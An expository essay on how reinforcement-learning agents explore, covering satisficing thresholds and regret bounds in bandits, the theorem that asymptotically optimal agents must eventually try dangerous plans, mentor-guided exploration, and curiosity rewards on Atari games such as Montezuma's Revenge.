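In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a language model collected its own experience. It had up to three attempts at each task and wrote a reflection after each failure. Success on a later attempt also earned discounted credit for the earlier ones, so a failed first attempt could be rewarded if it revealed something useful. The attempts stopped at the first success, which makes the goal satiable. Success rates were higher than with standard training on the same number of attempts, by 11 percentage points on a box-pushing puzzle, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated online shop.

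A failed attempt in those tasks does little harm beyond the delay, but training on total reward can fail badly when exploring means giving up a reward. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, used bandits in which the first arm always paid 0.5 and the others averaged 0 as a group, though some paid much more. Over 100 pulls, the best strategy is to search for a better arm and then stick with it. In four of five runs, RL², a well-known method that trains on the total, learned to pull only the sure arm, for a total of 50. Its average total was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. When the sure arm paid nothing, RL² explored well.

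Norman and Clune explain this by the order in which an agent learns. At first it can't reliably use a good arm even after finding one, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training therefore teaches it to avoid exploring, and it never gets the practice that would have made exploring worthwhile. They instead train one policy to explore and another to use what the first one finds, and combine them only afterwards. This method scored 127.7. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) similarly separates the two jobs for language agents, which get a fixed number of steps to look around before they receive a task.

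The separation removes one advantage of exploring for the sake of the goal. Norman and Clune warn that their exploring policy doesn't avoid negative rewards, so a robot chef trying out a recipe might make mistakes that hurt somebody. A planner that explores only for the goal would count the expected harm against trying the recipe, at least if its reward includes that harm.

A novelty bonus doesn't clearly solve the trap either. In a second set of tasks, agents had to search a dark room where most of the prizes were harmful, and a method with such a bonus did no better than RL². *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports that a bonus became redundant, and often harmful, when frequent rewards directly trained the memory that the task needed, but still helped when equally frequent rewards were for irrelevant steps.

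### Exploration from being allowed to retry

Exploring makes sense only for an agent that will get another chance. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into an objective called ReMax. It scores a policy by the best result of M tries instead of the average result of one, and accounts for the agent's uncertainty about each action's value.

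Suppose that one of two arms pays 1 and the other pays 0, and the agent thinks there is a 75% chance that the second arm is the good one. With a single try, it should always pick the second arm. With two tries, picking the same arm twice gains nothing, so it does better to mix. If it picks the second arm with probability p on each try, its expected best result is

0.75 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.25 × [1 − p²]

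This is highest when p is 0.75, at about 0.81. Always choosing the second arm gives 0.75. Once the agent knows which arm gives the reward, it no longer has a reason to mix, and the best policy is to choose that arm every time.

ReMax also responds to how good the unknown option could be. In another example, one arm always gives a reward of 2, and the other averages 1 but occasionally gives a jackpot. The best policy under ReMax tries the second arm only if the jackpot is larger than 2, and tries it more often as the jackpot grows. A cap on reward at 2 would therefore end the exploration, as it did for the caterpillar with the small stomach.

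Nishimori and colleagues built ReMax into PPO and tested it on four simplified Atari games, where it beat versions of PPO with bonuses for randomness or novelty. In Craftax, a large survival game, ReMax reached 11.87% of the maximum score. PPO reached between 11.66% and 11.85% with a bonus for randomness, and 9.31% without one. The agent uses its own estimates of what each action is worth to calculate how well several tries would have gone, without actually retrying anything.

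These agents explored without a bonus, but whether they did so from "the goal alone" is debatable. The designer has changed what the agent maximises. In the two-armed example, the mixing agent averages 0.625 per try, while the agent that always picks the second arm averages 0.75. The designer also has to choose M, much as the designer of a bonus has to choose its weight. In the games, the best M was between 1.2 and 1.4 tries, and larger values did worse. Nishimori and colleagues also think that most of the exploration they saw was random variation in actions. A robot that goes upstairs to check for a charger has to follow a plan for many steps, and their experiments don't show that ReMax produces this kind of exploration.

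### What perfect planning would cost, and what it would miss

Nobody can run the ideal planner on a problem of realistic size. Suppose the robot's building has 400 squares and 20 places where there might be a charger. For each place, the robot knows that there is a charger, knows that there isn't, or hasn't looked, so it can be in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states of knowledge. Multiplying by the 400 possible positions gives about 1.4 trillion states, before counting the robot's charge or the chance that a charger breaks. Arumugam and Singh note that exact solutions are intractable in general, although bandits are an exception. Designers have to use approximations, and many of those that take little compute leave out future learning.

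The ideal planner's choices also depend on its prior. If one bush in ten has food but the caterpillar believes only one in fifty does, it will stay on the weed and never find out that it was wrong.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves an extreme version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every world a computer could simulate. For any computable policy, however foolish, the paper constructs a prior that puts nearly all its weight on a world that looks normal while the agent follows that policy but gives no reward ever again after a single deviation. The agent then sticks to the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from it. Nothing it sees counts against the belief, because this world looks identical to the normal one until the agent deviates. This prior is contrived, but the caterpillar's mistake was an ordinary one.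 *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can fix the problem.

Even with a sensible prior, the planner may never find the best option. The impatient caterpillar, with γ at 0.8, stays on the weed although the bush might be full of food, and staying is the right choice given its beliefs and discount factor. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a theorem that generalises this. There are always some computable worlds in which a Bayes-optimal agent eventually decides that its policy is good enough and further exploration isn't worthwhile, although a better policy exists.

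This is a serious flaw in an agent that is supposed to find the maximum. It may not matter if the goal is satiable, because a robot that reliably gets enough charge has done its job even if there is a better charger upstairs. To guarantee that an agent would eventually do as well as possible in every computable world, researchers had to give up pure reward-seeking. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that has this guarantee, provided it plans only a limited distance ahead. The more Inq expects to learn from an exploratory expedition, the more likely it is to go, whether or not it expects to gain reward by going.

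## How much exploration a target needs and how much a maximum needs

A robot that keeps using a good enough charger when there may be a better one upstairs is *satisficing*. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in 1956 from "satisfy" and "suffice", and illustrated it with a mathematical model of foraging. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) recounts that Simon wanted models of choice to fit the information and computing power that people and animals have. In his models, an option is acceptable if it meets a threshold, called an *aspiration level*.

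A multi-armed bandit whose odds never change is the easiest place to measure how much less exploration an agent needs to meet a threshold than to find the best arm. *Regret* is the agent's total shortfall over time, measured from either the best arm's average or the threshold. Exploring can't do lasting damage in a bandit, so the agent loses only the extra reward that a better arm would have given.

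### Why the search for the best arm never ends

Suppose that arm A pays 1 point with probability 0.7 and arm B pays 1 point with probability 0.5. The agent doesn't know these odds, but after a while A's record is close to 0.7 and B's is close to 0.5. It still has a reason to pull B again, because B might really pay slightly more than 0.7 and have had bad luck. The chance that such an arm would average only 0.5 over m pulls is roughly e^(−0.087m). The 0.087 measures how different the two arms' results look:

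0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

If the agent gives up on B for good and is wrong, it loses a little on every remaining pull. To stop that expected loss from growing with the total number of pulls n, the agent has to reduce the chance of a mistake to about 1 in n. This takes

m ≈ ln n / 0.087

pulls of B. In a million pulls, the agent has to try B about 158 times, at a loss of 0.2 points each, so its regret is about 32. In a billion pulls, it has to try B about 238 times. The trials become very rare but never stop. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that, in the long run, no method that does well on all such problems can manage with fewer.

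### A threshold in place of the maximum

Now suppose the agent only wants an arm that pays at least 0.6 on average. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) gives a simple rule for this. The agent first pulls every arm once. After that, it pulls the arm with the highest average so far if that average is at least 0.6, and otherwise it picks an arm at random.

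Under this rule, the agent recovers from misleading early results. If B starts with a lucky streak, the agent keeps pulling it until its average falls below 0.6, then looks elsewhere. If A starts badly, the agent comes back to it because B's 0.5 falls short of 0.6. An agent that always pulled the arm with the better record could stay with B forever. Once A has a long record near 0.7, its average is very unlikely to drop below 0.6 again, so the agent has no more reason to try B. In the terms of the planning argument, the agent already has enough, so information about B has no value to it.

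Michel and colleagues prove that the expected number of pulls of an arm below the threshold is at most

1 + 2/d² + 2/e²

where d is how far that arm falls short of the threshold and e is how far the best arm exceeds it. Both are 0.1 here, so the limit is 401 pulls. For rewards that are always 0 or 1, a sharper standard inequality reduces it to about 100. That limit is the same for a thousand pulls or a trillion, whereas an agent that wants the best arm needs more than 100 trials of B once the total passes about 6,000 pulls.

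Even with a threshold, the agent must in the worst case try every arm, though only a limited number of times. Michel and colleagues also show that, on some problems, any method must lose an amount proportional to 1/d on every arm below the threshold, because it has to try the arm enough times to tell that it isn't good enough.

### How much doubt to tolerate

Reverdy and colleagues had earlier reached a less favourable conclusion. They distinguished the reward that an agent wants from the confidence it wants that it is getting that reward. One agent might insist on being certain that its arm pays at least 0.6, while another is content to be 95% sure. They concluded that the agent that insists on certainty never stops exploring and has logarithmic regret, much like an agent that wants the best arm. An agent that tolerates some doubt can settle after a finite number of pulls, of the order of

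ln(1/δ) / ε²

where δ is the tolerated doubt and ε is the gap between an arm's average and the threshold. With a gap of 0.1, reducing the doubt from 5% to 1% raises this from about 300 to 460, while halving the gap quadruples it. So an agent can reduce its doubt fairly cheaply but can never eliminate it.

Their claim about certainty was wrong for an agent that knows its threshold and can exceed it. Their proof used an older result about agents that pull several arms at once and so must identify all the best ones. As Michel and colleagues point out, an agent with a threshold needs to find only one good arm. Michel and colleagues count every pull of an arm below the threshold as a loss, with no allowance for doubt, and total regret is still constant.

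An agent that tolerates doubt can also lose a lot if it stops checking. Suppose it commits to an arm for good once it is 95% sure. If it wrongly picks B 5% of the time and loses 0.1 on every pull of B, its expected shortfall over a million pulls is 5,000. The measure that Reverdy and colleagues use doesn't count these losses, because the agent was confident enough in its choice. The rule with constant regret avoids them by updating the record of the arm in use, which takes no extra pulls. Likewise, a robot can notice without visiting another charger that its usual one has become slow.

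An agent whose goal is certainty itself, like the car painter, may also have a reason to gather resources for its checks.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to the average reward or to each reward. Suppose one charger always gives 6 units, and another gives 0 or 20 with equal probability. A robot that needs an average of 5 units per trip can use either, but a robot that runs flat after any trip that gives less than 5 can use only the first. Reverdy and colleagues handle the second case by scoring each trip as a success or a failure and setting a threshold for the success rate.

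### Setting the threshold too high

The agent has constant regret only if some arm's average reward exceeds the threshold. Suppose the designer sets the threshold at 0.8 when the arms' average rewards are 0.7 and 0.5. Neither arm's observed average stays above 0.8 for long, so the agent keeps picking at random. Over a million pulls it tries the worse arm, B, about half a million times, compared with 158 for an agent that tries to find the best arm. A goal that can be satisfied in principle but not in practice therefore produces far more exploration than a goal of maximising.

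Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, proposed a rule that copes better. The agent scores each arm as

n × (E − R)

and pulls the arm with the highest score. Here n is the number of times it has pulled the arm, E is the arm's average so far and R is the aspiration level. Suppose one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven pulls and another 0.6 over two. If R is 0.7, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent picks the arm it knows less about. If R is 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, and it stays with the familiar arm even though the other has a better average. The same formula makes the agent adventurous when it has too little and cautious when it has enough.

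Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the agent eventually picks only arms above R, if there are any. They also argue that its regret relative to the best arm is finite when R is exactly midway between the best and second-best arms. They acknowledge that this second proof uses approximations, but their simulations agree with it. A designer would rarely know enough to set R at that midpoint.

When R is out of reach, every score becomes negative, and the agent keeps the scores roughly equal. It therefore pulls arms closer to R more often. The table shows how many points per pull the agent loses in the long run, compared with always pulling A.

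| Threshold | Random choice when no arm is good enough | Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 or 0.2, depending on early luck | 0 or 0.2, depending on early luck |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Michel and colleagues solve this problem with a fuller method, Sat-UCB, which lets the agent recognise when its threshold is too high. The agent also keeps an optimistic estimate for each arm, equal to the arm's average plus a margin for uncertainty. As long as some optimistic estimates are above the threshold, the agent keeps looking among those arms. When none are, it switches to UCB1, a standard method that always pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Its regret relative to the best arm is then logarithmic, so an agent with an impossible target explores like one that seeks the maximum.

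In a test with 20 arms whose average rewards ranged from 0 to 0.95, Sat-UCB soon settled on an arm that met a threshold of 0.8, while UCB1 kept returning to arms below it. With a threshold of 1, which no arm could reach, Sat-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1.

### When there are too many options to try

A threshold saves the most exploration when there are many arms. If one arm in twenty is good enough, a random search needs to try about 20 on average to find one, whether there are a thousand arms or a million, while a search for the best has to consider them all. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) derives a limit on regret that depends on the share of actions that are nearly optimal rather than on the total number of actions. However, the agent may lose a little reward at every step by settling for less than the best.

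Discounting limits that loss. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) considers agents that accept any action within some distance D of the best. Settling for such an action forever loses at most D/(1 − γ). If D is 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the most it can lose is 5 points, so the agent should settle if finding a better action would lose more than that.

Some choices, such as the speed of a motor, have infinitely many options, and some of these will be just below the threshold. An agent needs on the order of a million pulls to tell an arm with an average reward of 0.599 from one with an average of 0.6, and its total shortfall over those pulls is around 1,000. An agent that had to rule out such arms one by one might never finish.

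*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) avoids this with a method called SELECT. The agent runs an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm for a while, then picks a random arm from those it pulled. It tests this arm a fixed number of times and computes a cautious estimate, which is the arm's average minus a margin for uncertainty. It keeps the arm as long as this estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise starts a new, longer round. An arm just below the threshold fails this test almost immediately, so the agent doesn't have to measure it exactly.

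If the best arm's average exceeds the threshold by some margin, SELECT has constant regret of roughly the number of arms divided by that margin. For 100 arms and a best average of 0.9, lowering the threshold from 0.89 to 0.8 cuts the regret from about 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If no arm reaches the threshold, SELECT does about as well as the maximising algorithm inside it. These results are averages over many runs, and Feng and colleagues found that single runs could have large regret too often. Their modified version makes this much rarer and raises the average regret only by a constant.

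### When a good arm can go bad

These guarantees assume that the arms never change, but they can, for example if somebody unplugs the robot's charger. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that a single change at an unknown time is enough to make regret logarithmic again in general, even if some arm always exceeds the threshold. If the agent knew when the changes would happen, it could start learning again after each one, and its regret would depend only on the number of changes.

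It is hard to tell when a run of poor results means that an arm has changed. If the agent reacts to every short run, it will often abandon a good arm by mistake, and a longer life gives it more chances to do so. If it waits for enough evidence to make such mistakes rare over n steps, it needs about ln n results from an arm that may already have gone bad. If the arms never change, the agent's entire record helps it decide, but after a change the old results mislead it.

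Even so, a threshold is much easier to meet than a maximum. Standard methods for tracking the best arm through L stable periods over n steps guarantee regret of about √(Ln), while Zhang and colleagues achieve about L ln n for the threshold. With two periods and a million steps, these are about 1,400 and 28, again ignoring constant factors. Constant regret is still possible in the special case where one arm is good enough throughout and no good arm ever goes bad.

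### When actions have lasting effects

A bandit model also leaves out the robot's position. After a wrong pull, the agent loses some reward but faces the same choice as before, whereas a robot that takes a wrong turn has to find its way back. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2025) proves that constant regret is possible even when actions change the agent's state. The result requires that some policy earns more than the threshold on average, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake.

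Their agent starts by trying every action in every state several times, then builds a model of the world. If the best policy in the model meets the threshold, the agent follows it for a while and then updates the model. If not, it goes back to collecting samples everywhere. When no policy can meet the threshold, a second version of the algorithm explores like a standard learner that seeks the maximum, and it has the same kind of guarantee. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner can't guarantee constant regret when the threshold exactly equals the best policy's average, although they think it is possible.

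If the threshold is so low that several policies exceed it, the agent may stay with one that isn't the best and fall further behind the maximum at every step. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner note that no algorithm can avoid this and still keep its regret constant relative to the threshold. An agent has to keep trying policies below the threshold to be sure of eventually finding the best one.

An agent with modest aims also needs a lot of initial sampling. It has to try each action in each state, and the number of trials for each is one more than the number of states. A robot that can move in four directions on 400 squares therefore has to make at least 641,600 moves. Some of those moves may send it down the stairs, which the proof allows because it assumes the robot can always get back up.

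### The agent that has to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption that every mistake is recoverable. It considers agents that, like Inq, are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every world a computer could simulate. Acting optimally here means only doing as well as possible from wherever the agent is, so an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if nothing it could do would improve its situation.

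They prove that such an agent must try every plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps coming up. Suppose that the robot has rolled down the stairs ten times, with bad results, and never does it again. There is a possible world exactly like its own so far, except that an eleventh roll would bring the highest possible reward forever. A computer could simulate that world, so the guarantee covers it, but the robot would fall short of the optimum there forever. The same argument applies after a hundred rolls or a million, and to any other plan.

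If an agent keeps trying a plan that has even a small chance of destroying it each time, the plan will eventually destroy it. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the agent has about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 attempts. The agent can avoid this only by losing the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent that can't find any way to destroy itself can't do much else either. They compare it to a patient in a psychiatric hospital that has taken away the patient's pens.

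The theorem depends on the No Heaven assumption. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and under the assumption the agent may receive the full reward any number of times, but no course of action keeps its rewards close to 1 forever from some point on. Without this assumption, a robot that already received nearly the full reward at every step would have nothing to gain from a world where the stairs lead to paradise. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent could stop exploring if people decided to give it near-maximal reward forever and designed it to recognise this, but that this would more or less freeze its behaviour. This arrangement also wouldn't stop the three best-known agents with the guarantee, including Inq, from exploring, because they try everything whether or not such a heaven exists.

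A satiable goal could provide the exception. If the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever it has at least 30 units of charge, and it can always stay above 30, it is already in heaven. But if a faulty charger leaves it below 30 on one step in a hundred, its average reward is 0.99, and the theorem applies again. An agent that maximizes reward would still have to try the stairs in case they led to the missing 0.01.

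A designer could instead drop the guarantee of optimality and ask only for an average of 0.9. Cohen and colleagues don't discuss thresholds, but their argument also applies to them. An agent guaranteed to reach 0.9 in every computable world where that is possible doesn't need to try the stairs while it averages 0.99. But if it is stuck at 0.8, it has to try everything, since any untested plan might bring it up to 0.9. An unreachable threshold wastes half the pulls in a bandit, and in a dangerous world the exploration it causes could destroy the agent.

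### Does a real agent need the guarantee?

Designers don't have to build an agent that takes seriously the possibility that an eleventh roll down the stairs will go differently from the first ten. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. The theorem also covers only what happens eventually, with no limit on how long that takes, so a robot that works for ten years might never get to the dangerous experiments.

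Cohen and colleagues largely accept this, and say it seems reasonable for an agent that weighs probabilities to stop exploring. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 after it, and there is an even chance that the date never comes. With γ at 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action still fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever work is about 1 in 103. Another attempt would bring the expected average below 0.46, so the agent does better to stop, even though it may be giving up a reward of 1 forever.

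The theorem is therefore a poor prediction of what practical agents will do, but a good reason not to demand optimality in every possible world. It also casts doubt on guarantees that designers do ask for. The proofs of low regret for many standard algorithms assume that every mistake is recoverable, and these algorithms are known to fall into traps in environments where some mistakes are not.

Cohen and colleagues offer a more modest guarantee with an agent called Mentee. Like Inq, Mentee is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, but it lets a mentor, who could be a human, choose the exploratory actions. The rest of the time it takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Since it starts with a limited amount to learn, the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. In the long run it earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position,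 provided that it gives little weight to rewards in the very distant future and that the mentor's policy is among those it considers possible.

A simplified version of Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid, where stepping on a trap meant a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee averaged more reward than both its mentor and three agents with the optimality guarantee, including Inq. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

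The comparison favours Mentee, because only its mentor knew about the traps. But the method would also rely on a knowledgeable mentor in practice, such as a pilot supervising an agent that flies or a surgeon supervising one that operates. The guarantee uses the mentor's record as its threshold, but Mentee still tries to get as much reward as it can. Cohen and colleagues warn that only its exploration is safe. When Mentee acts by itself, a wrong guess about an unfamiliar situation can still destroy it.

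## Why limited learners are given a curiosity reward

Few robots have a mentor who knows where the traps are, and none can work out the full value of a trip upstairs. Designers usually get such agents to explore by rewarding them for it. Even a designer who wants only a charged battery may have reason to reward the robot for seeing new rooms, because an agent that is bad at pursuing a goal may get closer to it by pursuing a slightly different one.

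### Choosing the reward separately from the goal

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program. Its designer wants it to win, but a reward for winning comes at most once a game. The program may win more often if it also gets a reward for taking the opponent's queen, even though taking queens is not the designer's goal.

The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that works best in this sense. The designer has a fixed measure of success and a set of candidate rewards. For each candidate R, the agent lives out its life learning from R, and the designer scores that life by the fixed measure. The optimal reward is

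R* = arg max over R of E[designer's score when the agent learns from R]

R* need not resemble the designer's measure. If the measure is itself one of the candidates, R* can't do worse than it, by definition.

The best reward depends on the agent as well as the designer's goal. In one of Sorg's simulations, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait for fish, worth 1 each. Fishing takes much longer to learn. The best reward leads the agent to eat worms if it lives for 25,000 steps and to fish if it lives for 26,000.

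### Why an animal that lives on food might enjoy exploring

For animals, natural selection plays the designer's role, and the measure is reproductive success. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated a world with one source of food and one of water. Only eating added to an agent's fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and all those that beat the best one based only on eating also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04. Under some other reward functions, the agent drank plenty but ate little.

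In a later experiment, Singh and colleagues put the food in two closed boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes. It gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step normally, but only −0.01 when a box was half open. The agent spent the first half of its life opening the boxes, and by the time food appeared it had already learned the way to both.

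This would explain why Montgomery's rats explored on a full stomach. A rat doesn't have to discover in its own lifetime that exploring leads to food. If its ancestors ate better because they liked exploring, it can inherit the liking and explore even when it isn't hungry. The simulations show that such a reward would be useful, but they don't show that it evolved. The experimenters also decided which features a reward could respond to, such as thirst or an open box.

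Sorg describes a similar explanation for why people fear snakes they know to be harmless. People are poor at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can kill them, so a crude inherited fear may serve them better than their own judgement. An animal that fully understood the world would need neither the fear nor the curiosity.

### The forager that did worse than chance

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) measured how much a limited agent can gain from a reward for exploring. Their agent is a simulated bird on a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. After eating the worm, the bird is sated for one step, then becomes hungry again, and a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square.

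The bird learns a model of its world by counting what followed each action, and it can plan as far ahead as it likes. Its weakness is that it treats what it senses now as everything there is to know. It therefore can't keep track of which corridors it has checked since its last meal. Sorg and colleagues gave it a reward with two parts:

reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

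Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.99 after a hundred. They searched for the best weights a and b, then ran each agent for 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating alone | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
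| Random movement | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best combination | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | – | – | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. Its model led it to expect food where it had last eaten, but each new worm appears somewhere else and stays there until the bird eats it. A bird that keeps returning to the last feeding place can therefore wait there forever, while one that moves at random enters the other corridors now and then.

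With the best combination, the bird searched the corridors systematically and found a worm about every 13 steps, although its model was no better at predicting where the food was. The unbounded agent, which remembered where it had looked, needed about 9 steps. The small weight on eating was necessary because without it the bird would have had no reason to eat a worm it was standing on. Singh and colleagues ran the same kind of bird for lives of only 10,000 steps and found the same ranking, with about 409 worms for the best combination, 61 for random movement and 1 when only eating was rewarded.

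A single worm satisfies this bird, but it does best if it never stops exploring, because the worms keep moving and the bird keeps forgetting where it has looked. If its curiosity reward faded with experience, the bird would eventually get stuck again.

In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. When the worm was beyond that range, all actions looked equally good and the bird wandered at random. Rewarding it for actions it hadn't taken recently made the search more orderly. In some cases, this helped at least as much as planning two steps further. But the bird never needed to look more than eight steps ahead to reach a worm, so once it could plan that far, no bonus could improve on the reward for eating.

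In three more experiments the agents had other kinds of limits, and rewarding curiosity was mostly the wrong way to compensate for them. One world had a dark room with two squares that the agent couldn't tell apart, so its model of the room was always wrong. The best reward included a large penalty for places where its predictions kept failing (a weight of −0.963) and only a slight bonus for novelty (0.047). A bonus for surprise would have drawn the agent into the dark room, but with this reward it learned to walk around the room, and the number of worms it ate per step rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895. In another world a fan blew the agent backwards, and a similar reward raised its intake from 0.0335 to 0.0806. The last task was to swing a jointed arm above a line, and there the best reward was mainly for height.

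### Do better agents gain less?

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's measure, and that the possible benefit shrinks as designers become able to build better agents. The first claim is nearly true by definition, since an unbounded agent already does as well as possible by that measure. The second is more useful, but the planning experiment doesn't show a steady decline. The benefit was largest at intermediate planning depths, and a bird that couldn't plan at all gained nothing from the bonus because it ignored every reward.

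Finding a good reward also takes computing time that the agent could spend on planning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, accounted for this time in a similar foraging world. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, an agent did better by spending some of that time learning a reward. With more, it did better by planning deeper using the designer's own measure. This fits the conjecture well. But planning deeper is not much use when the agent's model is inaccurate. In a larger world where the agents had to learn their own model, those that also learned a reward did better at every amount of computing time tested.

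How limited an agent is also depends on the task. Planning eight steps ahead is enough in the bird's corridors, but far too little in a building where the only charger is forty rooms away. If the conjecture is right, bonuses should help most on tasks far beyond the learner's abilities, and little on tasks an ordinary learner can already handle.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known of these difficult tasks is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids skulls and collects keys. The first level has 24 rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions. If an agent had an even chance of getting each one right, it would get all 70 right about once in 10²¹ attempts. The real odds are better because many routes lead to the key, but random play still rarely reaches it.

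*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a bonus usually abbreviated to RND. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers by training on the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is small on familiar screens and large on new ones.

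Their agent was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Even an agent rewarded only with the bonus, and not the score, found more than half of them. It didn't score consistently, though, because picking things up no longer brought a bonus once it had become familiar.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) compares RND with later methods on three hard games. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight also reward the agent for exploring. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached and returns to them to search further.

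| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,330 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

The two best methods on *Montezuma's Revenge* explore without training an agent to collect a bonus. Mhammedi and Cohan run many copies of the game at once, each making mostly random moves for a few steps at a time. When one copy loses a life, they replace it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring copy, breaking ties in favor of the one on the least familiar screen, as measured by the RND error. The search failed without this measure of novelty.

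The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. Mhammedi and Cohan's search has to return the game to an earlier position, which can't be done with a physical robot. They also turned off the timer in *Pitfall!* during the search.

### Bonuses on other games

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared several exploration bonuses with taking a random action now and then. They added each bonus to the same learning agent, Rainbow, and trained it on 200 million frames. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, random exploration did poorly, while agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points, and one whose bonus was based on estimated visit counts reached 5,000.

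However, on five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than random exploration, and on *Gravitar* random exploration did much better. On easier games, the count-based bonus usually made the agent worse, while RND neither helped nor hurt overall.

These results partly support the conjecture. Researchers had classified the games as hard because an older agent, DQN, failed at them with random exploration. Rainbow also explored randomly but matched the bonus methods on most of them, so a better learner had removed much of the need for a bonus.

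The harm on easy games comes from tuning. A bonus with the best weight can't hurt, because the designer can always set the weight to zero. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned their bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge* and used the same settings everywhere, as a designer might do without knowing in advance how hard a task is. They also trained for far fewer frames than Burda and colleagues, and left out some of the techniques that Burda's team combined with RND. Burda and colleagues reported record scores on *Gravitar* and *Venture*, so the bonus may do more with longer training.

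Exploration rewards are still useful even though learners have improved. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods of this kind still score zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its own bonus, which rewards the agent for improving its predictions, produced a respectable score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses rewards for exploring differently. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns features of the game that change slowly during play, such as which part of the map it is in. It then trains two skills for each feature, one rewarded for raising the feature's value and one for lowering it. In *Private Eye*, a single skill learned to reach a gun about 600 correct decisions away. Across ten difficult games, adding the skills multiplied the median score by 2.5. Wayfarer still never got a positive score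 on *Pitfall!*, although one of its skills could cross a deadly puddle.

### Language models that stop trying alternatives

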